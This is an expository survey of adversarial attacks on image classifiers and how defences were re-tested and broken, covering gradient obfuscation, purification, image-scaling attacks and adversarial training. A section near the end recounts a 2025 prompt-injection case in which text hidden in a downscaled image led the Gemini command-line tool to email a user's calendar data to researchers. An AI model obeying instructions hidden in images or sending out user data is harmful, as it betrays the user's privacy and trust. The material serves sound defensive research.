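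Reducing a picture to 4 bits per colour turns every value from 94 to 110 into 102, and turns 111 into 119. A small change within that range doesn't affect the output, so the slope is zero, and at the jump the slope is undefined. The software that computes gradients multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so a single rounding step makes the result zero for every pixel, however easy the network is to fool. JPEG compression has the same effect because it rounds its coefficients.

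Randomness makes the gradient unreliable. If the defence resizes and shifts each picture at random, the attacker computes a gradient for one size and position, and the model then uses another. Cleaning that takes many steps can also make the gradient extremely small or large. If each of 100 steps multiplies it by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it is left, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

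In all these cases the attack makes little progress, and a tester who counts the images it failed to change records them as robust.

### Approximating the step and averaging over the randomness

The standard answer to rounding is to run the real cleaning step when computing the model's answer, but to borrow the slope from a smooth function that behaves similarly. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The simplest substitute is to pretend that cleaning leaves the picture unchanged, which is nearly true of any cleaning good enough to use. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, then

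gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, computed at g(x)

In the 4-bit example, the true slope at a value of 108 is zero, but the borrowed slope keeps pushing the value up. When it reaches 111, the cleaned value jumps by 17 levels. Each step is inexact, so the attack needs more of them. The attack must also keep the real cleaning step in the forward calculation. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute there too, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

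The standard answer to randomness is to average the gradient over many random draws t₁ to t_k of the transformation, which researchers call expectation over transformation, or EOT:

average gradient = (1/k) Σ gradient of f(t_i(x))

Suppose the slope for one pixel value averages 0.1 across random draws, with a standard deviation of 1. One draw gives the correct sign 54% of the time, the average of 20 draws 67%, and the average of 100 draws 84%. A tester who uses too few draws therefore runs a weak attack without noticing.

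When cleaning involves a long computation, the attacker can approximate it all as a single step, or search only among images that the cleaning would leave unchanged.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to the defences in nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets set in the original papers. The table gives the defences that transform the input.

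| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy under attack, as claimed | Accuracy under attack, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, compression, rebuilding and quilting (Guo and colleagues) | ImageNet | over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of on/off switches | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
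| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which redraws the picture with an image generator | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Xie's group had considered it computationally impossible to attack many more of their random sizes and positions. But an attacker could average over a sample at each step instead of covering them all. This reduced the accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on a picture as successful only if the model got it wrong in all ten tries.

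Defense-GAN, tested on handwritten digits, was the one defence that the attack only partly broke. It replaces each picture with the closest one that an image generator can produce, and the attack got past it 45% of the time. Athalye and colleagues attribute the remaining robustness to the imperfect search for the closest picture. They also found adversarial digits that the generator could produce, which even a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. Any method that cleans a picture by moving it towards natural images can fail in the same way, because some natural-looking images also fool the classifier.

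The two papers that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training. Mądry's network kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, about what its paper had reported. Adding PixelDefend did not make it more robust, and the adversarially trained thermometer network did worse than Mądry's.

### Many random transformations

If an attacker can defeat any one transformation, a defender might combine many. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called BaRT that does this. Before classifying an image, BaRT applies up to ten transformations with random settings, drawn from a pool of 25 that includes added noise and reduced colour depth. The team had checked that they could defeat each transformation alone every time, but they hoped that no single perturbation could survive all the combinations.

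*Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the NVIDIA team's own paper, reports that a ResNet-50 with ten transformations kept 36% accuracy on ImageNet under attack, compared with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network. The paper claims a 24-fold improvement, a ratio that is so large mainly because the comparison network had almost no robustness. With five transformations, accuracy under attack was 16%. The defense lowered accuracy on clean images from 76% to 65%. No targeted attack succeeded against ten transformations.

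Raff and colleagues applied the lessons of 2018 when they attacked their own defense, BaRT. They averaged over up to 40 random draws and trained a small network to imitate each transformation, so that the attack could use the network's slope. But it was unclear how accurate the imitations were. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner tested this in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), using ten ImageNet classes and an L∞ budget of 16/255. They had to rebuild BaRT because the original code and weights weren't public.

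| How the attack obtained the slope of the transformations | Accuracy of the rebuilt defence |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.3% |
| Pretending that the transformations change nothing | 36.5% |
| Exact slopes where they exist, imitation networks elsewhere | 25.2% |

Using the imitation networks worked less well than ignoring the transformations. One likely reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network could depend only on input pixels up to ten places away, while cropping a 224 × 224 picture can move a pixel much further. In the ten-class tests, the original kind of attack left about twice as much accuracy as a better one, though these results can't replace the 36% that Raff's team measured on a thousand classes.

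Sitawarin and colleagues then used an automatic search for the best settings to build the strongest defence of this type they could, and attacked it. On the ten ImageNet classes, it kept 85.46% accuracy under AutoAttack with averaging and 70.79% under the usual averaging attack. An improved attack, with a different loss and a better rule for taking steps, reduced its accuracy to 6.34%. On CIFAR-10 the same attack left 29.91%, so the defence gave some robustness there, but less than Mądry's network has. Combining random transformations with adversarial training didn't match adversarial training alone.

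In its account, NVIDIA also makes an argument for BaRT that doesn't depend on the exact accuracy. Running all the attacks on BaRT took nearly a year of computing time on one of the company's DGX servers. NVIDIA compares this to cryptography, which only needs to make an attack require too much computation to attempt. Athalye and colleagues had rejected this kind of reasoning a year earlier, arguing that a defence is no more robust if it makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one.

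The comparison to cryptography is weak because a cipher's designers can estimate how much more computation the best known attack needs as the key gets longer. Raff's team knew only how much computation their own attacks had used, and three years later a better attack needed less.

### Purification with diffusion models

Cleaning methods have improved since PixelDefend, as image generators have become much better. In 2022 Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the picture. In one comparison in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025), raising the noise setting from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the method's robust accuracy from 40.63% to 48.24% and lowered its clean accuracy from 73.96% to 72.85%. At 0.4,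 robust accuracy fell to 41.67% and clean accuracy to 61.71%.

DiffPure is random and can take several hundred steps to remove the noise. Computing an exact gradient means keeping every step's result in memory. Nie's team instead used the adjoint method, which recalculates the steps in reverse, and combined it with AutoAttack. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). *NADD* (2026), which proposes a newer purifier, cites a 2023 re-evaluation by Lee and Kim as evidence that the adjoint method can overstate robust accuracy. Lee and Kim recommended also testing purifiers with projected gradient descent averaged over random draws.

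A purifier's measured accuracy depends heavily on the attack. For an attack that approximated the slope of the cleaning step, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the frequency-domain paper reports accuracies of 81.45% for DiffPure, 88.40% for Lee and Kim's purifier and 89.07% for its own method. AutoAttack had already reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 70.64%, so the approximating attack is clearly weaker, and high accuracy against it is little evidence of robustness.

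A small re-test in *Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much difference the gradient makes. Its first attack on a diffusion purifier took the gradient from an imitation network and left 69% accuracy with a budget of 8/255. The purifier's designers had already cut accuracy to 42.15% with half that budget, so the imitation was useless as a guide. The second attack used 100 steps of projected gradient descent on 64 images that the model had classified correctly, and the model still got an average of 28.1% of them right. That is about 20% accuracy overall, counting the images it gets wrong without an attack. The defence used only nine diffusion steps, so a full-length version may hold up better, and with 64 images the 28.1% could be off by about 11 points. The attack took two days on two A100s, which are large data-centre chips. That is about an hour and a half of processor time per image, which is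 substantial but well within the means of a determined attacker.

Newer tests are more careful but still limited by the computation they require. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) attacks its own purifier on 512 images, using 200 steps and averaging, and runs each test three times. *NADD* also uses 512 images and averages over 20 draws. With 512 images, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, as large as many of the reported improvements of new purifiers over old ones. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) computes its averaged attack on ImageNet through a stand-in for the cleaning process.

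The robust accuracy of purifiers has not fallen to zero, as that of the 2018 transformations did. The published figures are still best treated as the result of an unfinished search for attacks, because the strongest attacks take too much compute for most teams to run in full.

### Several resolutions at once

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) builds the cleaning into the classifier. It makes copies of a CIFAR picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, adds noise and small random shifts, and trains a network to classify the whole stack at once. It then combines the predictions of small classifiers attached to the network's inner layers, because an attack that makes the last layer classify a dog as a car often leaves the predictions from earlier layers correct.

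A voting rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. It shifts each layer's scores so that its top class scores zero, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across the layers is zero. Each class's final score is its third-highest value among the layers, so one badly fooled layer can't decide the outcome.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, and about 78% and 51% with a little. They also found that attacks without a size limit produced recognisable pictures of the target class, and proposed that a model whose adversarial images usually make sense to people will also be robust.

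In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the published version of the defense and attacked it on 100 test images from each dataset. Each of the last three attacks in the table extends the one above it.

| Attack, L∞ budget 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
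| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed with a plain average of the layers in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from leaving out CrossMax while computing the perturbation. CrossMax bases each class's score on one layer, and that layer changes as the attack proceeds. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this to hinder attackers. Zhang and colleagues found that it masks the gradient, so an attack on the full defence has trouble making progress. Perturbations computed against the plain average instead removed more than a third of the remaining accuracy. The random noise and shifts separately make the loss surface jagged, and averaging over many draws partly smooths it.

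With 100 images, the margin of error on an accuracy of 11% is about 6 points, far too small to explain the gap between 11% and 62%. The re-test didn't cover the larger, adversarially trained models behind the best claimed results, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan hadn't released them.

The first version of the re-test was wrong. Fort's *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) showed that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. Changes could therefore build up to 160 brightness levels, enough to turn any picture uniform grey. The re-test team, which had reported near-zero accuracy, acknowledged the error and published the corrected figures in the table. Fort's own preliminary test, with a stronger model that used all 54 layers and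 a properly limited attack, left more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The two sides now disagree about whether the defence keeps 14% or somewhat over 20%, but both figures are less than half the accuracy originally claimed.

Fort also argues that some of the remaining successful attacks shouldn't count. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures with a short list of possible labels, and most people agreed with the model that the house was a road and the sea a mountain. Gaziv's experiments make it plausible that people can share the model's errors, but two chosen pictures can't show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful perturbations looked like the target class, so human-like errors probably explain a small part of the missing accuracy. Their results also count against the idea that recognisable perturbations are a sign of robustness.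 ME-Net, an earlier cleaning defence, also had recognisable perturbations and low robust accuracy.

### What an attacker pays for not knowing

In every re-test so far, the attacker knows the cleaning method. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured what happens when the attacker doesn't. Their attacker sees only the label that a system returns and searches for a small perturbation by sending the system many altered pictures. Against a bare ImageNet classifier, the average perturbation had an L2 length of 3.7. When the system resized or compressed pictures first, the same attack needed up to 28.5, more than seven times the length. More queries and careful tuning didn't close the gap. An attacker who ignores the cleaning step wastes queries on changes that the step removes.

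Part of the effect occurs because an equally faint change has a larger L2 norm on a larger picture. In one test, the system shrank 1,024-pixel pictures to 224 by keeping only some of the pixels, and the L2 norm of the attacker's changes rose from 3.6 to 16.5. Spread evenly, 16.5 on the larger picture and 3.6 on the smaller one both come to 2.4 brightness levels per value, so the changes were about as faint. JPEG compression doesn't alter a picture's size, so its effect is easier to interpret. At quality 60, it raised the norm from 3.6 to 9.2.

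Cleaning loses most of its advantage once the attacker works out which step is used. Sitawarin and colleagues guessed a step, made pictures that should be identical after cleaning if the guess was right, and checked whether the model gave them the same label. On publicly hosted models, this took an average of about 50 queries for common resizing settings, 70 for JPEG quality, and 632 when any size from 200 to 800 pixels was possible. The attacks continued to improve for about 10,000 queries, so identifying the step adds relatively few, and the attacker has to do it only once per system.

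Against JPEG, the informed attacker needed a change of length only 1.5, less than it needed against a classifier with no cleaning. Rounding can enlarge a small change as well as erase it, as with the checkerboard at quality 75, and an attacker who knows the steps may be able to use the enlargement.

Cleaning with neural networks held up better. One learned compressor raised the length to 25.1 for an uninformed attacker and 15.8 for an informed one. In targeted attacks, knowing about the compressor hardly helped: the length was 78.6 for an uninformed attacker and 75.8 for an informed one, against 19.1 for the bare classifier. The paper's summary says that informed attacks regain their full strength, which is true of cropping and the simplest resizing but not of these compressors. Sitawarin and colleagues also cite work showing that adding a little random noise to each input hinders every existing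 attack that relies on labels alone. Quilting's designers told Athalye and colleagues that it may be stronger when the attacker doesn't know exactly how it rebuilds a picture.

So cleaning is useful in practice against an attacker who can only send queries, provided that the cleaning is hard to identify or imitate. Plain resizing or JPEG compression protects the model for a few hundred queries.

### What evidence would show that a cleaning defence works

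A single run of a standard attack isn't enough to show that a defence works. A model defended by the tuned random transformations kept 85% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 6% under a better attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that persistence with known ideas is now enough to break a defence, so designers should try all of those ideas before publishing. They add that, apart from adversarial training, every defence supported only by tests has eventually been broken. A new cleaning method therefore needs stronger evidence than its designers' failure to break it.

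Some checks reveal a weak test without the need for a better attack. An attack is broken if it leaves accuracy above zero when its budget is large enough to turn any picture grey. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and random guessing shouldn't succeed where a gradient-based attack fails. An attacker with full access to the model should also do at least as well as one without it. The thermometer defence failed this last check in its own paper, where accuracy was 80% under a white-box attack but 67% under perturbations borrowed from another model.

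Zimmermann and colleagues devised a more direct check. A tester retrains the model's last layer so that every input has a known adversarial image nearby, then runs the attack on the modified model. A sound attack should find an adversarial image every time. The attack used in the original evaluation of the multi-resolution defence succeeded in only 60% of cases, so running this check before publication would have exposed the problem. Fort's discovery showed that attackers' results need checking too. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and use a separate program to measure the changes and the model's accuracy.

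Tests of random defences need a clear rule for what counts as a successful attack. If an altered picture has a one in five chance of fooling the model on each try, a single test will usually record it as safe, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of fooling the model at least once. The tester should report the success rate for both single and repeated tries. The defence should also resist attacks better than the same network with adversarial training alone, which thermometer encoding and PixelDefend did not.

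Passing all of these checks does not guarantee that a defence is robust. A guarantee requires a proof, such as the probabilistic one that randomised smoothing provides by averaging a model's answers over many noisy copies of a picture.

A defender who claims only to make attacks harder should test that claim against an attacker who first uses queries to identify the cleaning step. The test should compare the number of queries and the size of the perturbation the attacker needs with and without the defence, on pictures of the same size. Purifiers are the obvious defences to test this way, because they are random, slow to imitate and, like the compressors that held up best, built from neural networks.

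## How resizing can reveal an image nobody saw

Resizing often weakens a perturbation, but attackers can also exploit it. Many image models accept pictures of only one size, such as 224 × 224 pixels, so software shrinks larger pictures before the model processes them, while a person sees the original. If the software ignores most of the original pixels, an attacker can make the two versions show completely different things.

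In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this with a picture of a sheep. When a sample program shrank the picture to 224 × 224 pixels, it showed a wolf instead, and the classifier correctly labeled it "White Wolf".

### One pixel in sixteen

The simplest way to shrink a picture is nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies one original pixel for each pixel of the small picture and ignores the rest. For example, shrinking a picture from 896 × 896 to 224 × 224 pixels keeps one pixel from each 4 × 4 block. The small picture therefore depends on only 50,176 of the 802,816 original pixels, or 6.25%, and the other 752,640 could show anything without changing it.

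Suppose a patch of light grey has a value of 200 and the hidden picture needs a dark value of 50 there. The attacker lowers just one pixel in a 16-pixel block by 150. The average of the block falls by only about 9 levels, so a person who sees the block as a single patch will hardly notice. Resizing keeps only the changed pixel, so the model receives the dark value of 50.

Area scaling takes the average of all 16 pixels instead. Lowering one pixel by 150 now moves the result by only 9 levels. To bring the average down to 50, the changes in the block have to add up to 2,400 levels. No pixel can fall by more than 200, so the attacker would have to darken at least 12 of the 16, and the dark patch would be obvious in the large picture too.

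### Aliasing

If software shrinks a picture by keeping only every fourth pixel, stripes that repeat every five pixels will appear four times as wide as they really are, measured at the original scale. This error is called aliasing. To record a pattern correctly, a program has to take at least two samples for every repeat. Aliasing often happens by accident, for example in photographs of finely woven cloth. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) describes image-scaling attacks as deliberate aliasing, in which the attacker chooses the false pattern.

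Bilinear and bicubic scaling seem safer because they blend neighbouring pixels. In many implementations, however, the area they blend has a fixed size, 2 × 2 pixels for bilinear and 4 × 4 for bicubic, however much the picture shrinks. Beyond a certain point, there are gaps between these areas, and the software never reads the pixels in the gaps. If the area is σ pixels wide and each side of the picture shrinks by a factor of β, the share of pixels that the software reads is at most

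(σ / β)²

The table applies this formula. The last row is for a square picture, 4,000 pixels a side, that shrinks to 224.

| Each side shrinks by a factor of | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear, fixed width | Bicubic, fixed width | Area scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 1.6% | 6.25% | 25% | 100% |
| 17.9 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 100% |

An attacker can therefore make the attack easier by submitting a larger picture. Even the 100% for bicubic scaling is an overestimate, because pixels near the edge of each area have very little weight.

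The remedy is to widen the blended area as the picture shrinks, which programmers call antialiasing. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three widely used libraries. Pillow widened the area for bilinear and bicubic scaling but not for nearest neighbour. OpenCV and TensorFlow, in the versions current at the time, kept it fixed for all three methods. Each library also offered area scaling, which reads every pixel, but none used it by default.

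### Which systems were vulnerable

Xiao and colleagues tested the scaling functions in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three popular frameworks for building neural networks, and found nearly all the default ones vulnerable. They did not test area scaling. Their attack also worked on image recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, without their being told how these services shrank pictures. Baidu's service labelled another sheep "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94. The attack also affected mainstream web browsers.

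*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) gives a narrower estimate, that only some of the preprocessing methods on popular platforms are vulnerable by default. In its tests, antialiasing removed the threat completely but reduced performance by a couple of percent.

Attackers could also use the method on training data. A person checking the pictures at full size would see nothing wrong, but the network would learn from the hidden images.

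### Tests of the fixes

Quiring and colleagues took 600 pairs of ImageNet photographs and hid one photograph of each pair in the other. They tested whether a classifier recognised the hidden photograph after the altered picture was shrunk. A successful attack must also go unnoticed by people at full size, so they checked this by showing some of the altered pictures to 36 people.

| Scaling method or defence | Did the shrunken picture get the hidden photograph's label? | Did the hidden photograph show at full size? |
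|---|---|---|
| OpenCV and TensorFlow: nearest neighbour, bilinear, bicubic | Nearly always | Mostly not, once each side shrank by more than a factor of 5 |
| Pillow: bilinear and bicubic | 87% for bilinear, nearly always for bicubic | Yes, people always noticed it |
| Pillow, attacker limits the number of heavily changed pixels | 0% for bilinear, 0.83% for bicubic | Yes, in the single success |
| Area scaling, attack designed for it | 100% | Yes, in every picture the researchers inspected |
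| Median or random filter before a vulnerable method | Never | Not applicable |

With area scaling, the attacker could still make the small picture show anything, but only by ruining the large one. Its values typically differed from the original photograph by about 95 brightness levels. When the researchers picked pairs of photographs that already looked alike, the typical change fell to about 40 levels, just within the limit they had set for a possible success. The conclusion that these attacks failed therefore depends on the researchers' own inspection of the pictures.

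Area scaling also leaves faint traces of the altered pixels, because they still count towards the average, and the classifier sometimes gets the original photograph wrong as a result. The filters in the last row of the table avoid this by replacing each pixel that the scaling method will read with either the median of the pixels around it or one of them picked at random. After the median filter, the classifier gave the original photograph's label for at least 99.6% of the attacked pictures. The random filter is faster, but the figure was only 88% for some scaling methods.

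An attacker who knew about the median filter made little progress until they could change about 40% of the pixels around each pixel the software reads, but changing 20% already left clear marks in the image.

Other researchers try to detect manipulated pictures instead of repairing them, as in the framework *Decamouflage* (2020). One check shrinks a picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), Quiring, Müller and Rieck report that they can reliably detect attacks that replace the whole picture, even when the attacker knows about the detector. But as Quiring's group pointed out in 2020, a system that detects an attack still needs a way to handle the rejected picture.

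### AI products in 2025

Five years after researchers published these fixes, widely used AI products still had the problem. The security firm Trail of Bits described it in August 2025 in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. The firm's researchers hid text, instead of a second photograph, in pictures. The text became readable only after the product had shrunk the picture, and the model followed it as if it were an instruction from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attack worked on Google's Gemini web interface, programming interface and command-line tool, on Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant, and on Genspark, an AI product from another company.

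In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the Gemini command-line tool a picture that looked harmless, and the tool sent the user's calendar data to the researchers' email address. This was possible partly because the tool was connected to Zapier, a service that links different apps, and the default settings for that connection approved every action without asking the user. The tool also showed no preview of the picture. Vertex AI Studio did show a preview, but of the full-size picture, not the smaller one the model received.

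Google's response is known only at second hand. According to AllMind, a market news site, the company acknowledged the research but said the default configuration was not vulnerable, because a user would first have to turn off safeguards. This is a fair point about the calendar theft, although a user who copied Zapier's standard settings might not have realised they had done so. It doesn't address the finding that models received different pictures from the ones people saw, because that finding did not depend on those settings. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* quotes no vendor.

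Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads so that pictures don't need to be shrunk. If a product has to shrink them, it should show the user the version that the model will read, even in command-line tools. Text in a picture should never be able to start a sensitive action unless the user confirms it. Trail of Bits advises against relying on a safer scaling method, whereas Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling. The tests support area scaling against the attacks in the table, and Trail of Bits doesn't report an attack that defeats it. But a company may not know how every part of its software shrinks pictures, and showing the shrunken picture and asking for confirmation work with any scaling method.

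The researchers later presented the work at Black Hat Europe, a security conference. The abstract in Thinkst's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025) extends the concern to other processing steps, including dithering, which imitates shades of colour with patterns of dots, and changes to audio.

### Why this is a different weakness

The scaling attack gives the person and the model different inputs, whereas an ordinary adversarial image makes them respond differently to the same input. A person shown the exact picture that the model received in the sheep example would say "wolf", as the model did, but would still say "panda" when shown the model's input for Goodfellow's panda. Even a network with perfect robust accuracy would call the hidden wolf a wolf, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network.

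Area scaling prevents the attack because it averages the large picture's pixels, so the small picture can show only what is already there at full strength in the large one. An attacker can still design an ordinary perturbation that accounts for the averaging, because smooth changes remain after it. A preview of the small picture would expose the wolf or the hidden text, but the altered panda would still look like a normal panda.

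Even with area scaling, the shrunken image differs from the original. Small print that a person can read at full size may vanish. Some pictures combine one image in fine detail with another in broad shapes, so people see one up close and the other from across a room. Shrinking such a picture keeps mainly the broad shapes. A preview would reveal these changes if someone looked at it. An AI assistant that collects pictures from websites by itself has nobody to show a preview to, so the rule about confirming sensitive actions matters more in that case.

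### Combining both weaknesses

An attacker can also hide an ordinary perturbation in the few pixels that the software reads. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) tested this for an attacker who sees only the label that a system returns. They used ImageNet pictures of 672 × 672 pixels, which OpenCV's bilinear method shrank to 224 × 224. To compare pictures of different sizes, they divided the L2 length of each perturbation by the shrinking factor, which is 3 here. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with 20,000 queries per picture and a limit of 1.0 on this scaled length. Spread evenly, a perturbation at that limit changes each value by less than one brightness level.

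| Attack | Success rate | Median length of perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|
| On the 224 × 224 picture, with no scaling step | 53% | 0.94 |
| On the 672 × 672 picture, using the weakness in the scaling | 90% | 0.28 |
| The same, with the median filter in place | 67% | 0.68 |

The attack succeeded even more often on larger pictures. On a task with photographs of faces, with 10,000 queries and a budget of 2.0, the success rate was 10.8% without a scaling step, 59.6% for pictures 672 pixels a side, and 90.4% for pictures 1,120 pixels a side. The method also worked on a commercial image recognition service from Tencent. With 3,000 queries per picture, which cost $1.18, it succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the ordinary attack.

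The median filter did worse here than in Quiring's tests because the attacker had to change its output much less. Replacing a sheep with a wolf requires large changes to many pixel values, but a perturbation shifts each median by only a few levels, which takes fewer changes. Three detection methods also failed, because the hidden changes were too small to stand out. Quiring and colleagues' claim that their defence prevents all possible attacks is therefore true only of attacks that replace the picture.

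Gao and colleagues couldn't get past the random filter, even with full access to the system. Picking a pixel at random gives every pixel in the area the same influence on average, just as area scaling does, so the attacker has no high-influence pixels in which to hide changes. Resizing also helps the attacker only under budgets like L2, because an L∞ budget limits every pixel equally, including the few that the software reads.

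Even a perfect filter would remove only the advantage the attacker gains from scaling. The ordinary attack in the first row of the table doesn't use scaling, and it still fooled the network on 53% of the pictures.

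## Whether training and scale can remove the weakness

Cleaning a picture or safely shrinking it doesn't change the network, so a good enough perturbation can still fool it. Adversarial training does change the network. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 rose from 44% in 2017 to 75% in 2024, as researchers trained larger networks on far more pictures. Some expect more data and compute to keep closing the gap with people. Others point out that people are hard to fool without any such training, and suspect that more data and compute won't change how networks learn. The argument also depends on the benchmark, because some of its attacked pictures no longer show the object named in their label.

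### Training against an attacker

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a single formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, L is its loss on picture x with label y, E is the average over all pictures, and δ is any perturbation within the budget. The inner part is the attack, and the outer part is the training against it. If training could bring the worst loss close to zero, almost no permitted perturbation would fool the network.

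In practice, training only approximates the inner part. For each batch of pictures, the program runs a seven-step attack on the current network and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. It then computes new perturbations for the next batch, because the old ones no longer suit the changed network. The method relies on Danskin's theorem, under which the slope of the loss at the worst perturbation equals the slope of the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for neural networks, but the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

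Training against a weak attack isn't enough. When Mądry's group trained with the one-step attack at 8/255, the network adapted to the narrow range of perturbations the attack produces. It did poorly on ordinary pictures and had no robustness to projected gradient descent.

The network also has to be large. Adversarial training requires it to give the same label to a whole box of pictures around each training picture, so the boundary between labels must bend more than it would to separate the training pictures alone. Small networks that could learn handwritten digits with ordinary training gave every picture the same label when trained against the stronger attack.

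Each attack step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that the common ten-step form of adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Mądry's CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues described a task in which no training method can avoid such a loss.

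In their task, each picture has one strong value, which agrees with the label 95% of the time and which a small change can't reverse. It also has many faint values, say 3,072, each with an average of 0.054 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds up the faint values is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who may change every value by 0.108 can reverse the direction of all the faint averages and reduce that classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong value is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

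Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong value agrees with the label with probability p, a classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%.

The proof applies to tasks in which the strong evidence is unreliable. Photographs may not be like this, because the object in one is usually clear enough for a person to name with confidence. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found in 2020 that CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes always differ by at least about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, nearly seven times the budget of 8/255. A function that classifies all these pictures correctly and robustly therefore exists, but this doesn't show that a network can learn it from the available pictures.

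*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones to measure how much accuracy on unaltered images adversarial training usually loses. The adversarially trained models trailed the best ordinary classifiers by an average of 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.9 on ImageNet. Those classifiers often have better designs, so it is fairer to compare each model with an ordinary network of the same architecture. The table gives the average gap for the models with an exact match.

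| Pictures and budget | Models compared | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |

The ImageNet figure is probably too low, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from an older training recipe. The gap has narrowed over the years. One ImageNet model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points, but the older recipe may explain that too.

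### More pictures, real and generated

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues showed that learning to be robust can take far more examples than learning to be accurate. They studied two classes whose examples are normally distributed around opposite centres. For a suitable spread, one labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs up to about √n times as many, whatever the learning method, where n is the number of values in each example. For a CIFAR-10 picture, √n is about 55.

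The reason is that small effects add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues described. A classifier learned from few examples has a small error in each of its weights. On ordinary pictures these errors mostly cancel, but an attacker can choose each change to match the sign of the corresponding error.

Training on extra pictures can raise both clean and robust accuracy, which suggests that at least part of the trade-off between them on photographs comes from a lack of data. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* lists two networks from 2020 with the same architecture. The one trained on CIFAR-10 alone had a clean accuracy of 85.29% and a robust accuracy of 57.14%. Extra pictures raised these to 91.10% and 65.87%.

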